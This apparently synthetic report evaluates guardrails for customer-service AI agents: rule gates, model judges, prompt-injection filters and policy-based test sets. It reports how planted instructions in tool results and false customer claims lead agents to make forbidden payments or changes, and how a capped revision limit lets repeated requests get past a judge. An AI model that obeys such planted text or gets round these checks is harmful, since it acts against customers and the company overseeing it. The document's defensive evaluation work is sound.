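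About one in seven of the gate's blocks were mistakes. Faults in the software connecting the gate to the records stopped 72 calls, and two rules stricter than the benchmark's policy stopped another 164.

Without a gate, the models completed 72.7% of the tasks. With a gate that returned only a notice that the call had not run, they completed 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. When the gate also returned the broken rule and a hint, they completed 70.9%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Adding the rule and hint reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of denied actions that agents corrected and completed from 34 to 48.

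With the more informative gate, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in retail but rose by about 2.5 percentage points in both airline and telecom, a difference the overall figure doesn't show. One of the stricter rules may explain part of the retail drop. It let agents modify a retail order only once, and agents' calls violated it 158 times across the two versions of the gate.

Software can sometimes find a correction for a denied call. A wrong value in the call caused 252 of the denials. For 88 of these, a search program found a similar call and proved that the rules allowed it. The most common correction was to send a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran the search on recorded denials, so no agent received a correction. A corrected call would still have to pass the gate, including any rule that required the customer's approval.

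These tests included no attackers, so Sankar and colleagues used DTap, a platform for testing agents against prompt injection. They gave the agents permission to read the customer's records but not to change anything.

| Share of DTap cases | No gate | Read-only gate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
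| Legitimate customer-service tasks completed | 71.1% | 29.0% |

A company could get much of this protection without a gate by removing the agent's write tools, so the test shows little about whether a gate can let honest refunds through while stopping fraudulent ones. The drop in task completion is also somewhat exaggerated, because about half of the lost tasks were medical ones in which the gate blocked patient registration. Without the medical cases, completion fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required a change, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and task completion stayed at 75%.

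### How a sentence becomes a rule

People had to correct LeanGuard's rules by hand. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tried to automate these corrections and counted the defects they found. Their employer, Corners, has not released the software, but they published every rule their gate enforced.

A person first prepares a list of conditions that the software can test, such as "the cabin is basic economy" or "the user has confirmed". There were 34 of these for the three τ²-bench settings. For each condition, the person also records which tools can satisfy it and which values in a tool call it reads. The rest is automatic:

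1. Software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition on the list and to the tools it should cover.
3. Ordinary software checks the proposed rules, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. The software writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from.

For example, the model turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks the flight-change tool whenever the cabin is basic economy. The model has to write every rule as a condition for blocking a call. In an earlier version that let it write rules more freely, the model sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. The model's output also varies between runs, so Yu and colleagues ran this step five times and kept the rules that most runs agreed on.

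### Why extracted rules can't simply be switched on

The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. But the agent can only authenticate a customer with one of two tools, which look up the customer by e-mail address or by name and zip code. The rule blocked those too, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool.

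A gate enforces the rule exactly as written, even when a person would see what the sentence meant. Yu and colleagues' software finds such defects by comparing the rule with the list of tools and the values each tool accepts, without a second model or another check of the policy text.

| Check | Defect | Airline rules affected | Retail rules affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule leave its own solution available? | It blocks the tools that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
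| Does a confirmation rule cover only changes? | The customer has to approve lookups | 5 | 0 |
| Does the tool supply the value the rule reads? | The rule tests something the call doesn't contain | 8 | 1 |
| Can any tool satisfy the condition? | The rule can never be met | 5 | 0 |
| Does the rule name particular tools? | It covers everything | 11 | 2 |

Where possible, the software repairs the rule. It kept the authentication rule but removed the two lookup tools from its coverage.

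Only 10 of 79 proposed airline rules and 5 of 53 retail rules were kept, but most of the others were not defective. The five runs often produced the same rule, so the software merged 42 airline duplicates and 45 retail duplicates. The checks found structural defects in 29 airline rules (37%) and 7 retail rules (13%), and the vote removed three more airline rules and one more retail rule.

Leaving the checks out is a better way to test them. When Yu and colleagues did this with a separate set of proposed rules, 8 of the resulting 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A more powerful model had the same problem. One of its airline rules would have blocked every call, because it required authentication before any of the 14 tools could run and the airline setting has no tool for authenticating anyone.

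The checks test one rule at a time, so they miss conflicts between rules. At the invented shop, one rule might require an account lookup before any order lookup, and another might require the reverse. Each rule passes by itself, but together they block both tools. Yu and colleagues confirmed that a pair of rules that conflict this way loads without a warning.

### Replaying old conversations

A structurally sound rule can still be wrong. In the telecom setting, the policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue.

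To catch this kind of error, Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations in which an agent with no gate had completed the task, and counted how often the new rules would have blocked its calls. The telecom rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), but none of the 44 calls to the other tool it covered, which restores a suspended phone line. The sensible repair is therefore to remove the rule from the payment tool and keep it on the line-restoration tool.

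Yu and colleagues flagged a rule for review if it refused at least 90% of a tool's calls. None of the airline or retail rules reached that level, although one would have refused five of the six flight bookings. Most of the refusals were for a second change made on a single confirmation, which a live agent could have fixed by asking again. Replaying recorded conversations can't show this, because each one continues as if the call had run.

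A high threshold also misses rules that are wrong only some of the time. The basic economy rule went into use even though it blocked the whole flight-change tool. The airline's policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if they keep the same flights, and a later review of refused calls found four cabin changes that the rule should have allowed. A rule people wrote by hand for the same clause contained the same mistake.

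Replay also needs old conversations. A company launching its first agent has none, so it would have to generate some in simulation.

### What the NOMOS rules achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the surviving rules on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model in τ²-bench's airline and retail settings. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because any gate would look perfect if measured by its own rules.

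| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write calls that reached the tools | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Of these, calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Conversations that completed the task | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Completed without breaking a rule | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The retail result is easier to interpret because the agent made almost as many changes with the gate as without it. In the airline setting, the number of write calls fell by two thirds, so the 2.6% comes from a much less active agent. Airline agents still completed more tasks, but in 22 of the 50 tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, and leaving the records alone can be the correct result. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with a Llama model, the agent succeeded in 117 of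 250 conversations (46.8%), although the gate let only 28 write calls through. At least 89 of those successes therefore involved no change to the records. An airline also needs to know how often the gate obstructs passengers who are entitled to a change, which these scores don't show.

The size of the improvement also depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. Yu and colleagues' main count requires a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent has listed, the violation rate falls from 36.8% without the gate to 2.6% with it for the airline, and from 13.6% to 5.3% for retail. The drop is still large, but for retail, the gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

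Sankar and colleagues found so few violations by ungated agents, at least 33 calls in 1,390 conversations, partly because they could not check consent in those recordings. Missing confirmation accounted for 61% of the NOMOS gate's airline refusals and 84% of its retail refusals. The two teams also tested different models.

Most of the violations that the NOMOS gate allowed came from gaps in its rules. Of the 40 in retail, 21 came from two policy clauses that the compiler never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Another 13 happened because the confirmation rule did not cover the tool that changes a customer's address. A missing rule produces no error message, so a company should record which rule, if any, enforces each clause of its policy.

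### Planted instructions and the source of each value

Yu and colleagues also tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which tool results contain planted instructions. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote one page of policies for each of its four settings. The banking page produced three rules. The agent may pay only people whom the user has named or who already appear in the transaction history, may set only a password that the user supplied, and may make only changes the user requested.

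| AgentDojo setting | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | Attacks, gate | Legitimate tasks completed, no gate | Legitimate tasks, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (office tasks) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

A rule that trusts only what the user named blocks more legitimate tasks when those tasks often require the agent to act on something it has read. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay. Slack users ask the agent to open a link that a colleague posted, and the rule can't distinguish that link from an attacker's. The invented shop is closer to the bank because its customers mostly ask for changes to their own orders.

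In 8 of the 288 banking attacks, the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history, although the customer had not asked for the payment. AgentDojo counted these attacks as failures because the attacker received nothing, so the attack success rate was still zero. The third rule should have stopped these payments, but the software that tested the rule treated any payment to a known payee as requested.

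The Slack tests also revealed a rule that never blocks anything, the reverse of the authentication problem. The rule checked a value called "recipient", but most of the tools it covered had no value with that name. With this rule in place, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. After an added check replaced it with a broader rule, no attacks succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

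Yu and colleagues wrote these policies knowing what AgentDojo's attacks targeted, and they revised the banking policy after seeing it block legitimate tasks. The τ²-bench results are better evidence on this point because the benchmark supplied its own policies.

### Generated code, Datalog and rules written by hand

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM had models write the checks as ordinary Python code. A model first matches parts of the policy to tools and invents example requests, some that obey each rule and some that break it. It turns these examples into tests, then rewrites the code until it passes or the allowed attempts run out. People can review both the matches and the finished code.

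That review is necessary because code can pass tests written by the same model and still be wrong. A model that misreads a clause can write the same misreading into both the code and the tests. On 61 tests that the researchers wrote by hand, the best model's code passed 82% on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching.

Even so, the code helped on the 22 airline tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. The agent's success rate in a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks it got right in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. Reminding the agent of the policy before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. The study left out tasks in which every request was permitted, so it doesn't measure false refusals. Developers can now try the method in the *Policies (Beta)* component of Langflow, a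 tool for building agents.

Zwerdling and colleagues describe checks that can read the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that the team's public code generates checks without this ability, so they would be unable to tell whether a customer had confirmed a change. A company should test whether the generated checks can read the conversation before relying on them.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) wrote their rules in Datalog, a language first developed for querying databases. Their gate, FORGE, records which messages and tool results may have influenced each tool call. A rule can therefore block an e-mail to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a private file may have influenced the e-mail. A model can translate the written policy into Datalog. The company then checks that every requirement in the policy has a rule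 and that every rule has a basis in the policy.

FORGE is the only one of these gates whose designers tested it on τ²-bench with leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline setting and from 86.3% to 87.4% in retail. Stronger models leave a gate less to correct, and Gemini's airline score fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The airline rules have to extract facts from the customer's messages, such as the reason for cancelling. *PolicyGuide* (2026) criticises this approach for reducing the meaning of a conversation to simple conditions or keyword matches, which unexpected phrasing could presumably defeat.

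On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced successful attacks but also completed fewer legitimate tasks, a similar trade-off to NOMOS. Palumbo and colleagues used the older GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that reminder alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of legitimate tasks. Adding rules that checked whether the user had asked for each action and where its target came from reduced these figures to 0.9% and 62.5%. A stricter policy, which blocked important actions once the agent had read any untrusted text, lowered the attack success rate only slightly further, to 0.6%, but cut task completion to 33.2%.

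People can also write the rules themselves. Yu and colleagues cite *Reason Less, Verify More*, in which four hand-written gates raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. In their own airline test, agents completed 42.8% of tasks with 16 hand-written rules and 47.6% with the 10 that NOMOS compiled. The difference is small, and Yu and colleagues don't claim that compiled rules are better in general.

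Writing the rules by hand is probably better for a company the size of the invented shop, which has six write tools and needed only seven rules for one refund. Compiling rules automatically makes more sense for a company with hundreds of clauses that change often, but NOMOS still requires somebody to write the list of conditions and the code that tests them. Either way, the shop should run the structural checks and replay old conversations, since the basic economy mistake shows that people misread policies too.

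### What a proof leaves open

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's program always decides as the formal definition of its rules requires, whatever happened earlier in the conversation. This rules out bugs in the part of the gate that evaluates rules, but the rules themselves may not express what the company meant.

For example, when a customer has been locked out, the invented shop stops counting toward its 30-day limit on the date she started recovery. A programmer who knows only the sentence on the returns page would count up to the date of the refund call. If recovery took her past day 30, the gate would then refuse her, and the proof would show only that the gate had correctly applied the rule as coded.

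Sankar and colleagues' own rules had gaps too. When they reviewed guarded conversations, they found policy requirements that nobody had written as rules, such as a limit on the total mobile data an agent may add to an account. They also found errors in the approval records, which a separate model had produced in place of a real approval screen. One record left out the customer's limit on what she would pay.

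Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for their guarantee, and both apply to any gate. Every relevant action must pass through the gate, and the facts it receives must be true. Instagram's reset service shows why the first condition matters, since a gate on one route does not protect a faulty route beside it. The second condition fails if a courier reports the wrong delivery date or an attacker puts a false value into a record the gate relies on.

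A gate also acts only when the agent proposes a call. If an agent wrongly tells a customer that she can't have a refund, it makes no call, so the gate has nothing to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method. The gate doesn't check the agent's messages either. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, though the gate didn't allow a change to any record in those attacks. The harm was in the text, such as a wrong bill amount or a request for the customer's card details under a pretext.

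## Using models to filter messages and judge actions

A gate can check a delivery date or an amount, but no field in the company's records shows whether a customer asked for a cancellation or only asked what one would cost. *PolicyGuard*, which places a model judge between the agent and its tools, lists 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy. Software can check 14 of them from the tool call alone and another 10 using an earlier lookup. The other 19 depend on what was said in the conversation, such as the passenger's reason for cancelling or whether the agent offered insurance. An approval screen can replace a typed "yes", but it can't check most of the other requirements in this group.

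Code also can't tell a gift note with a birthday greeting from one with planted instructions.

A second model can act as an input filter, screening the customer's message or text that a tool returns, such as a support ticket, before the agent reads it. It can also act as a model judge, evaluating a write the agent proposes. Judging is needed much less often than filtering because most steps in a support chat change nothing.

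### How an input filter works

Developers usually train a small language model on many texts labelled as attacks or harmless. The model gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Abuse filters work the same way but are trained on examples of threats and harassment. A shop should be careful with abuse filters, since they may block a rude customer who is owed a refund for a lost parcel.

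A filter works best on text that resembles its training examples. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined PIGuard, a filter whose published training data included 53 of the 62 attack texts in one test. The training data presented them as short prompts, while the test hid them inside the results of shop lookups. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the results containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those containing one of the other attacks, so training on an attack text didn't help PIGuard catch it in a lookup result.

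A plausible lie may look nothing like an attack. If a customer of the invented shop writes that her lamp never arrived, the words are the same whether or not she is lying. A filter that reads only her message can't tell the two cases apart at any threshold, though the courier's record might show which is true. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly reports that filters usually miss well-developed attacks that use planted text, because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, much as a company limits the refunds a human support worker can give.

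### Error rates on customer-service text

Liu tested fifteen filters on text from simulated customer service. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for 675 τ-bench tasks, which produced 1,533 harmless lookup results, and then added attacks to product names, which an outside seller might write in a real online marketplace. The table shows six of the filters and one general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, which also saw the customer's request. The false-alarm columns use each filter's default threshold, and the detection columns use a threshold that flags 1% of harmless results.

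| Filter | Harmless τ-bench results flagged | τ-bench tasks with a false alarm | τ-bench attacks caught | AgentDojo attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 1.6% | 100.0% | 82.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% | 73.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% |
| Sheltron | 4.4% | 6.7% | 95.2% | 20.1% |
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 20.9% | 52.7% | 2.1% |
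| ProtectAI v2 | 66.9% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 5.4% | 9.6% | 78.3% | 55.3% |

ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business e-mails, but it would have interrupted four in five customer-service tasks in which nothing was wrong. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a message from a bank tool confirming that a password had been updated. A company therefore has to measure false alarms on its own lookup results, which takes little effort because it can run the filter over old ones.

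Detection rates are harder to predict than false-alarm rates. Filters that raised many false alarms on τ-bench tended to do so on AgentDojo too, but how well a filter caught attacks on one benchmark was a poor guide to how well it caught them on the other. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a third benchmark, which resembled its training data. The best detection figures in the table are also optimistic, because Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless text as in the test, and the attacks came from fixed public collections, so they didn't adapt to the filter.

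Small details of the setup can matter as much as the choice of filter. For example, Sheltron takes a label for each text's source. When Liu labelled the τ-bench results "other" instead of "tool results", Sheltron's false-alarm rate rose from 4.4% to 85.6%.

These figures cover text from tools, not messages from customers. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested filters on prompts in general. One of their filters had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (1 means that a filter catches every attack and flags nothing else), but it also flagged about a third of a set of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. They tried every threshold on the three filters they had trained, and none kept the F1 score at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of those harmless prompts.

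They chose difficult prompts, so a third is not an estimate for a live support chat. The subject matter is still a concern, because customers who write about a hacked account or a suspicious login code are discussing security and often need help most. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) attributed 30% of a filter's false alarms to harmless technical instructions, 26% to discussion of security or platforms, and 20% to words with several meanings. A customer who asks the shop's agent to ignore her last message because she mistyped the order number could easily set off such a filter.

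### A 1% false-alarm rate at the invented shop

Suppose the invented shop handles 10,000 chats a day, of which 10 come from attackers. Its filter catches 90% of attackers and flags 1% of honest customers. It blocks 9 attackers and about 100 of the 9,990 honest customers, so roughly 92% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. In general,

share of flagged chats that are attacks = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)),

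where p is the share of chats that are attacks, t is the share of attacks the filter catches and f is the share of honest chats it flags. Here that is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. To block no more honest customers than attackers, the filter could flag at most 0.09% of honest chats, and a threshold that strict would probably miss more attackers as well.

The problem grows if the filter checks several texts in each chat. If each of five checks has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The shop would then block about 490 honest customers a day. In practice, the errors would probably cluster in certain chats, so fewer customers would be blocked.

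The filter may still be worthwhile even though it flags about 11 honest customers for each attacker, because one account takeover can do more harm than a hundred delayed chats. With so many false flags, though, the shop probably shouldn't end a chat just because the filter flags it. It could instead withhold the write tools until the customer logs in again, so that a wrongly flagged customer can still track her parcel. Sending every flagged chat to an employee would be less effective, since most of those chats would come from honest customers.

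### JevAct: confident answers to fixed questions

A model that judges proposed account changes can consider one specific action instead of looking for anything suspicious. Anthropic uses model classifiers to approve or block actions in Claude Code, its programming tool. For customer service, *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, an October 2026 system that divides the work between code and a model.

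Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into checks for each write tool. It writes yes/no questions about the conversation, code that computes facts from the records, and a rule for combining the answers. The airline's six write tools had 86 questions in total, including whether the customer had requested a cancellation or only asked about one.

When the agent proposes a write, the code first checks the records. A separate model, Kev, then answers the questions by outputting only a probability for each possible answer. JevAct counts an answer as "no" if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, and as "yes" otherwise.

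Suppose a customer of the invented shop asks what would happen if she cancelled her lamp order, and the agent proposes to cancel it. The code finds no problem because the lamp hasn't shipped. If Kev assigns a 2% probability to her having requested a cancellation, JevAct discards the call and sends the agent the reason. At 30%, JevAct would let the cancellation through, even though Kev rated "no" more likely than "yes".

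JevAct is lenient toward the agent in two other ways. Its developers dropped 17 of the airline questions because Kev had confidently answered them against the agent in more than 10% of logged calls. If the code check crashes, JevAct counts that as no violation, whereas LeanGuard would block the call.

The largest gains came in τ²-bench's telecom setting, where JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up before it has tried the required troubleshooting steps. Across eight agent models, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and for the stronger Opus 5.5 from 74.6% to 82.5%. Much of this gain may come from agents persisting with repairs, so it is weak evidence that JevAct stops forbidden changes. The gain also disappeared when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, played the customer, with a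 change of −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

In the airline tests, four of six agent models solved more tasks in all three runs and two solved fewer. GPT-4.1 gained 10 percentage points, while the small gpt-oss-20b lost 4. There were only 50 tasks, so each one counts for 2 points.

Further tests with GPT-4.1 in the airline setting suggest that ordinary code produced most of the improvement. With one run per task, success rose from 50% without checks to 68% with the code alone and 72% with the code and Kev. Kev's questions alone raised it to 57.1%. Sending back every write once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, left success at 50%. For gpt-oss-120b, though, sending back every write helped as much as the full system, so for some agents the benefit may come simply from a second attempt.

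### Why JevAct is not a barrier

JevAct limits how many times it can reject a proposed account change. If the invented shop used the standard limit of two revisions and its agent proposed a refund 40 days after delivery, JevAct could discard the first two calls, but the software would run a third without checking it. After the second rejection, JevAct tells the agent to reply to the customer instead of calling the tool again, but nothing enforces that instruction.

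The limit keeps a mistaken check from trapping an honest customer in an endless loop. It suits a system designed to help an agent correct its own mistakes. But a customer who can get the agent to keep requesting the same refund may eventually receive it. A rule that must never fail therefore needs a gate that still blocks the call on the third attempt.

Kev also misses many incorrect calls. On 260 airline write calls that the researchers had labelled as correct or incorrect, it flagged 32 of the 101 incorrect ones and only 2 of the 159 correct ones. Even if Kev had answered every question correctly, it would have missed 42 of the incorrect calls, because they broke none of the policy rules that the questions check. A call can comply with the policy without being what the customer wanted.

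### PolicyGuard: a judge that reads the whole conversation

PolicyGuard's judge receives the written policy, a checklist for the tool, the proposed call and the conversation so far. It assesses each requirement, then passes the call or blocks it with a message stating the missing step. Calls to read tools skip the judge. Unlike JevAct, PolicyGuard checks every new attempt at a write.

The table shows results for 50 airline tasks with four runs each. The delay is the median time for a check that passed. The extra time per task also includes the conversation needed after a block.

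| Agent | Judge | Solved in all four runs, no judge | With judge | Delay per check | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 7.9 s | 13 s |
| GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.4-mini | 46% | 52% | 2.6 s | 0.4 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 11.3 s | 19 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 19.2 s | 45 s |

With the full-size judges, all three agents passed every run of the 24 tasks where the right outcome was to refuse, without getting worse at tasks that required a change. The benefit was tiny outside the airline setting. GPT 5.4 gained the equivalent of one task out of 114 in retail and one in telecom.

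The gain depends on the judge model. Replacing GPT 5.4 with its smaller version removed nearly all the extra time but also halved the improvement. JevAct's judge has a similar weakness with long conversations, where a smaller version of Kev caught 2 of 32 incorrect calls and the full version caught 11. A company that switches to a cheaper judge therefore has to measure the errors again.

A separate judge also worked better than self-review. GPT 5.4 gained 4 points when it reviewed its own proposed writes, compared with 12 when a separate judge reviewed them using the same policy and checklist. The judge was also GPT 5.4, so the difference came from making review a separate job rather than from greater ability.

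The judge needed to read the conversation to tell whether the customer had agreed to a change. When the researchers hid the customer's and agent's messages from a simpler version of the judge, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it was supposed to make a change.

Yu and colleagues, who built the NOMOS gate, wrote their own version of PolicyGuard and found that it increased the average length of a simulated airline conversation by 74%. Their version made 347 judge calls in 250 conversations, while their code gate decided in microseconds without calling a model. A customer who is also logging in again would probably accept a ten-second delay before an e-mail change, but would find it annoying before every small correction to an order.

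### Can a customer's words sway the judge?

A customer's false claims can mislead the judge, because it needs the customer's words to work out what she wants. PolicyGuard instructs the judge to trust facts only if a tool result confirms them. The researchers tested this on the 24 airline tasks that called for a refusal, using two kinds of false claim and planted text in tool results.

| Test | Refused correctly in all four runs, no judge | With judge |
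|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| False claim of a supervisor's approval | 18 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| False claim that earlier checks took place | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Planted text in tool results | 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

The judge was still useful in every test, but it didn't repeat its perfect record in any of them. The attacks were also simple, each using one fixed claim or text. With planted text, two forbidden calls got through in 96 runs with the judge, compared with 11 without it. The researchers found that the planted text didn't directly cause either of the two, but they warn that the instruction to trust tool results doesn't distinguish a reliable field, such as a delivery date, from free text that an outsider may have written.

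The agent can also mislead the judge. In one run, the agent said that a gift card had $200 on it, enough to cover a $192 fare difference, and the judge approved the payment. The card didn't have enough money on it, and the airline's software rejected the call. Checking the card's balance in the records would have caught the error without any need to interpret language.

Judges can also be too strict. In another task, the customer confirmed the changes and the payment in full sentences and told the agent to go ahead. The Gemini judge blocked the call because she had not replied with the single word "yes". The agent solved this task in all four runs without a judge, but in only one run with the judge.

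*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which simulated customers told a retail agent false stories and adapted them to its replies. Averaged over six agent models, the failure rate was 39.3% with no defence, 30.9% with code checks modelled on Zwerdling and colleagues' work, and 29.9% with a judge modelled on PolicyGuard. These rates overstate how often customers obtained something forbidden, because they also count cases where the agent resisted the attack but didn't complete the legitimate request that remained.

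Reading the conversation gave the judge almost no advantage here. It let the judge detect a missing approval, which the code couldn't do, but it also exposed the judge to the false story, while the code checked only the call and the records. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out, though that can't be confirmed from the published averages.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also used a score that rewards an agent for refusing an attack only to the extent that it completes similar legitimate requests. That score rose by 8.6 points with the code checks and by 2.0 with the judge, so the judge seems to have hindered honest customers more often. In PolicyGuard's airline tests, the judge did better than the code checks. Code checks reduced the number of change tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all four runs from 13 to 5, while the judge raised it to 15. A model had generated that code, and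 the airline's rules depend heavily on what people say in the conversation. At the invented shop, where a refund depends mostly on dates, amounts and an approval record, a judge would add much less.

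## Building a test set that covers the rules

A company can learn how well its guardrails work only by testing them on requests whose correct outcome it already knows. The written policy is the best source of these requests, because each rule separates requests the agent must carry out from requests it must refuse.

### Four cases for each rule

Each rule needs at least four tests: a request it clearly allows, one it clearly forbids, one it barely allows, and one it barely forbids. The clear cases show whether the guardrail applies the rule at all. The borderline cases catch mistakes such as coding "fewer than 30 days" where the policy means "no more than 30 days". Amazon's sample refund rule, which blocked a refund of exactly $500, would have failed a borderline test.

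| Rule of the invented shop | Clearly allowed | Just inside | Just outside | Clearly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund within 30 days of delivery | Day 12 | Day 30 | Day 31 | Day 90 |
| Refund no more than she paid ($40) | $20 | $40.00 | $40.01 | $400 |
| Cancel only before the parcel ships | Ordered this morning | Packed, still in the warehouse | Left a minute ago | Delivered |
| Act only on her own account | Her order, sent to her home | Her order, sent to a friend | Her husband's order, sent to her home | A stranger's order |

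The last rule has no numeric threshold, so its borderline cases are lookalikes. An agent that decides ownership by the delivery address would get both wrong.

Each forbidden case should break only one rule. If a refund request is both late and for too much money, an agent that ignores dates can still pass by refusing it because of the amount. Writing cases near a rule's limit exposes questions the policy doesn't answer, such as which time zone determines when day 30 ends. Exceptions need their own cases, such as a late refund for a customer who started account recovery before day 30.

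A finished case specifies the account's starting state, what the customer wants and knows, and what the records should contain afterwards. The shop should write the expected result before running the agent, because a tester who has already seen a plausible answer may be tempted to accept it.

### Counting combinations

Coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests include, and testing an agent that can change accounts requires several lists. Tool coverage means the tests include a right and a wrong use of every write tool. Rule coverage means they include all four cases for every clause of the policy. The tests should also include each state an account can be in, such as normal, frozen or in recovery, each kind of person who might be asking, and each kind of pressure.

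Test cases in which the customer pushes for something forbidden need their own list, because an overall score can hide how often an agent gives in. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the recorded conversations of 13 models on τ-bench's airline tasks. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar consistency scores, but on 13 tasks with this kind of pressure, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

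Suppose the invented shop wants to test every combination of its six write tools, four types of rule (identity, confirmation, timing, and the values in the call), three kinds of requester (the account holder, a relative acting for her, and an impostor), and four kinds of pressure (none, a false claim, an omitted fact, and persistence). That gives 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 288 combinations. Writing and checking 288 conversations by hand would take a small shop weeks, and testing each one in several account states would multiply the number again.

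Pairwise coverage needs fewer cases. It requires every value to appear at least once with every value from each other list. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a tool and a rule type, and each case covers only one, so the shop needs at least 24 cases. This arrangement shows that 24 are enough.

| Tool | Identity | Confirmation | Timing | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change delivery address | Holder, no pressure | Impostor, false claim | Relative, omission | Holder, persistence |
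| Change e-mail address | Relative, false claim | Holder, omission | Impostor, persistence | Relative, no pressure |
| Send login reset | Impostor, omission | Relative, persistence | Holder, no pressure | Impostor, false claim |
| Cancel order | Holder, persistence | Impostor, no pressure | Relative, false claim | Holder, omission |
| Issue refund | Relative, no pressure | Holder, false claim | Impostor, omission | Relative, persistence |
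| Close account | Impostor, false claim | Relative, omission | Holder, persistence | Impostor, no pressure |

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three particular values at once. The grid pairs refunds with impostors, refunds with false claims, and impostors with false claims, but no case has an impostor making a false claim to get a refund. There are 288 possible combinations of three values (the same number as before, by coincidence). Each case contains four of them, so 24 cases can cover at most 96 combinations, or a third. Covering all 288 would take at least 96 cases.

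The grid also can't replace the boundary cases. Its only test of refund timing involves an impostor, so a working identity check would stop the request before the 30-day limit mattered. It also leaves out anything that isn't on the lists, such as ten small refunds spread over a month. The arithmetic assumes that every combination makes sense, but a tool for closing an account may have no values to get wrong. The shop would replace a case that doesn't make sense with one that keeps the other pairs covered.

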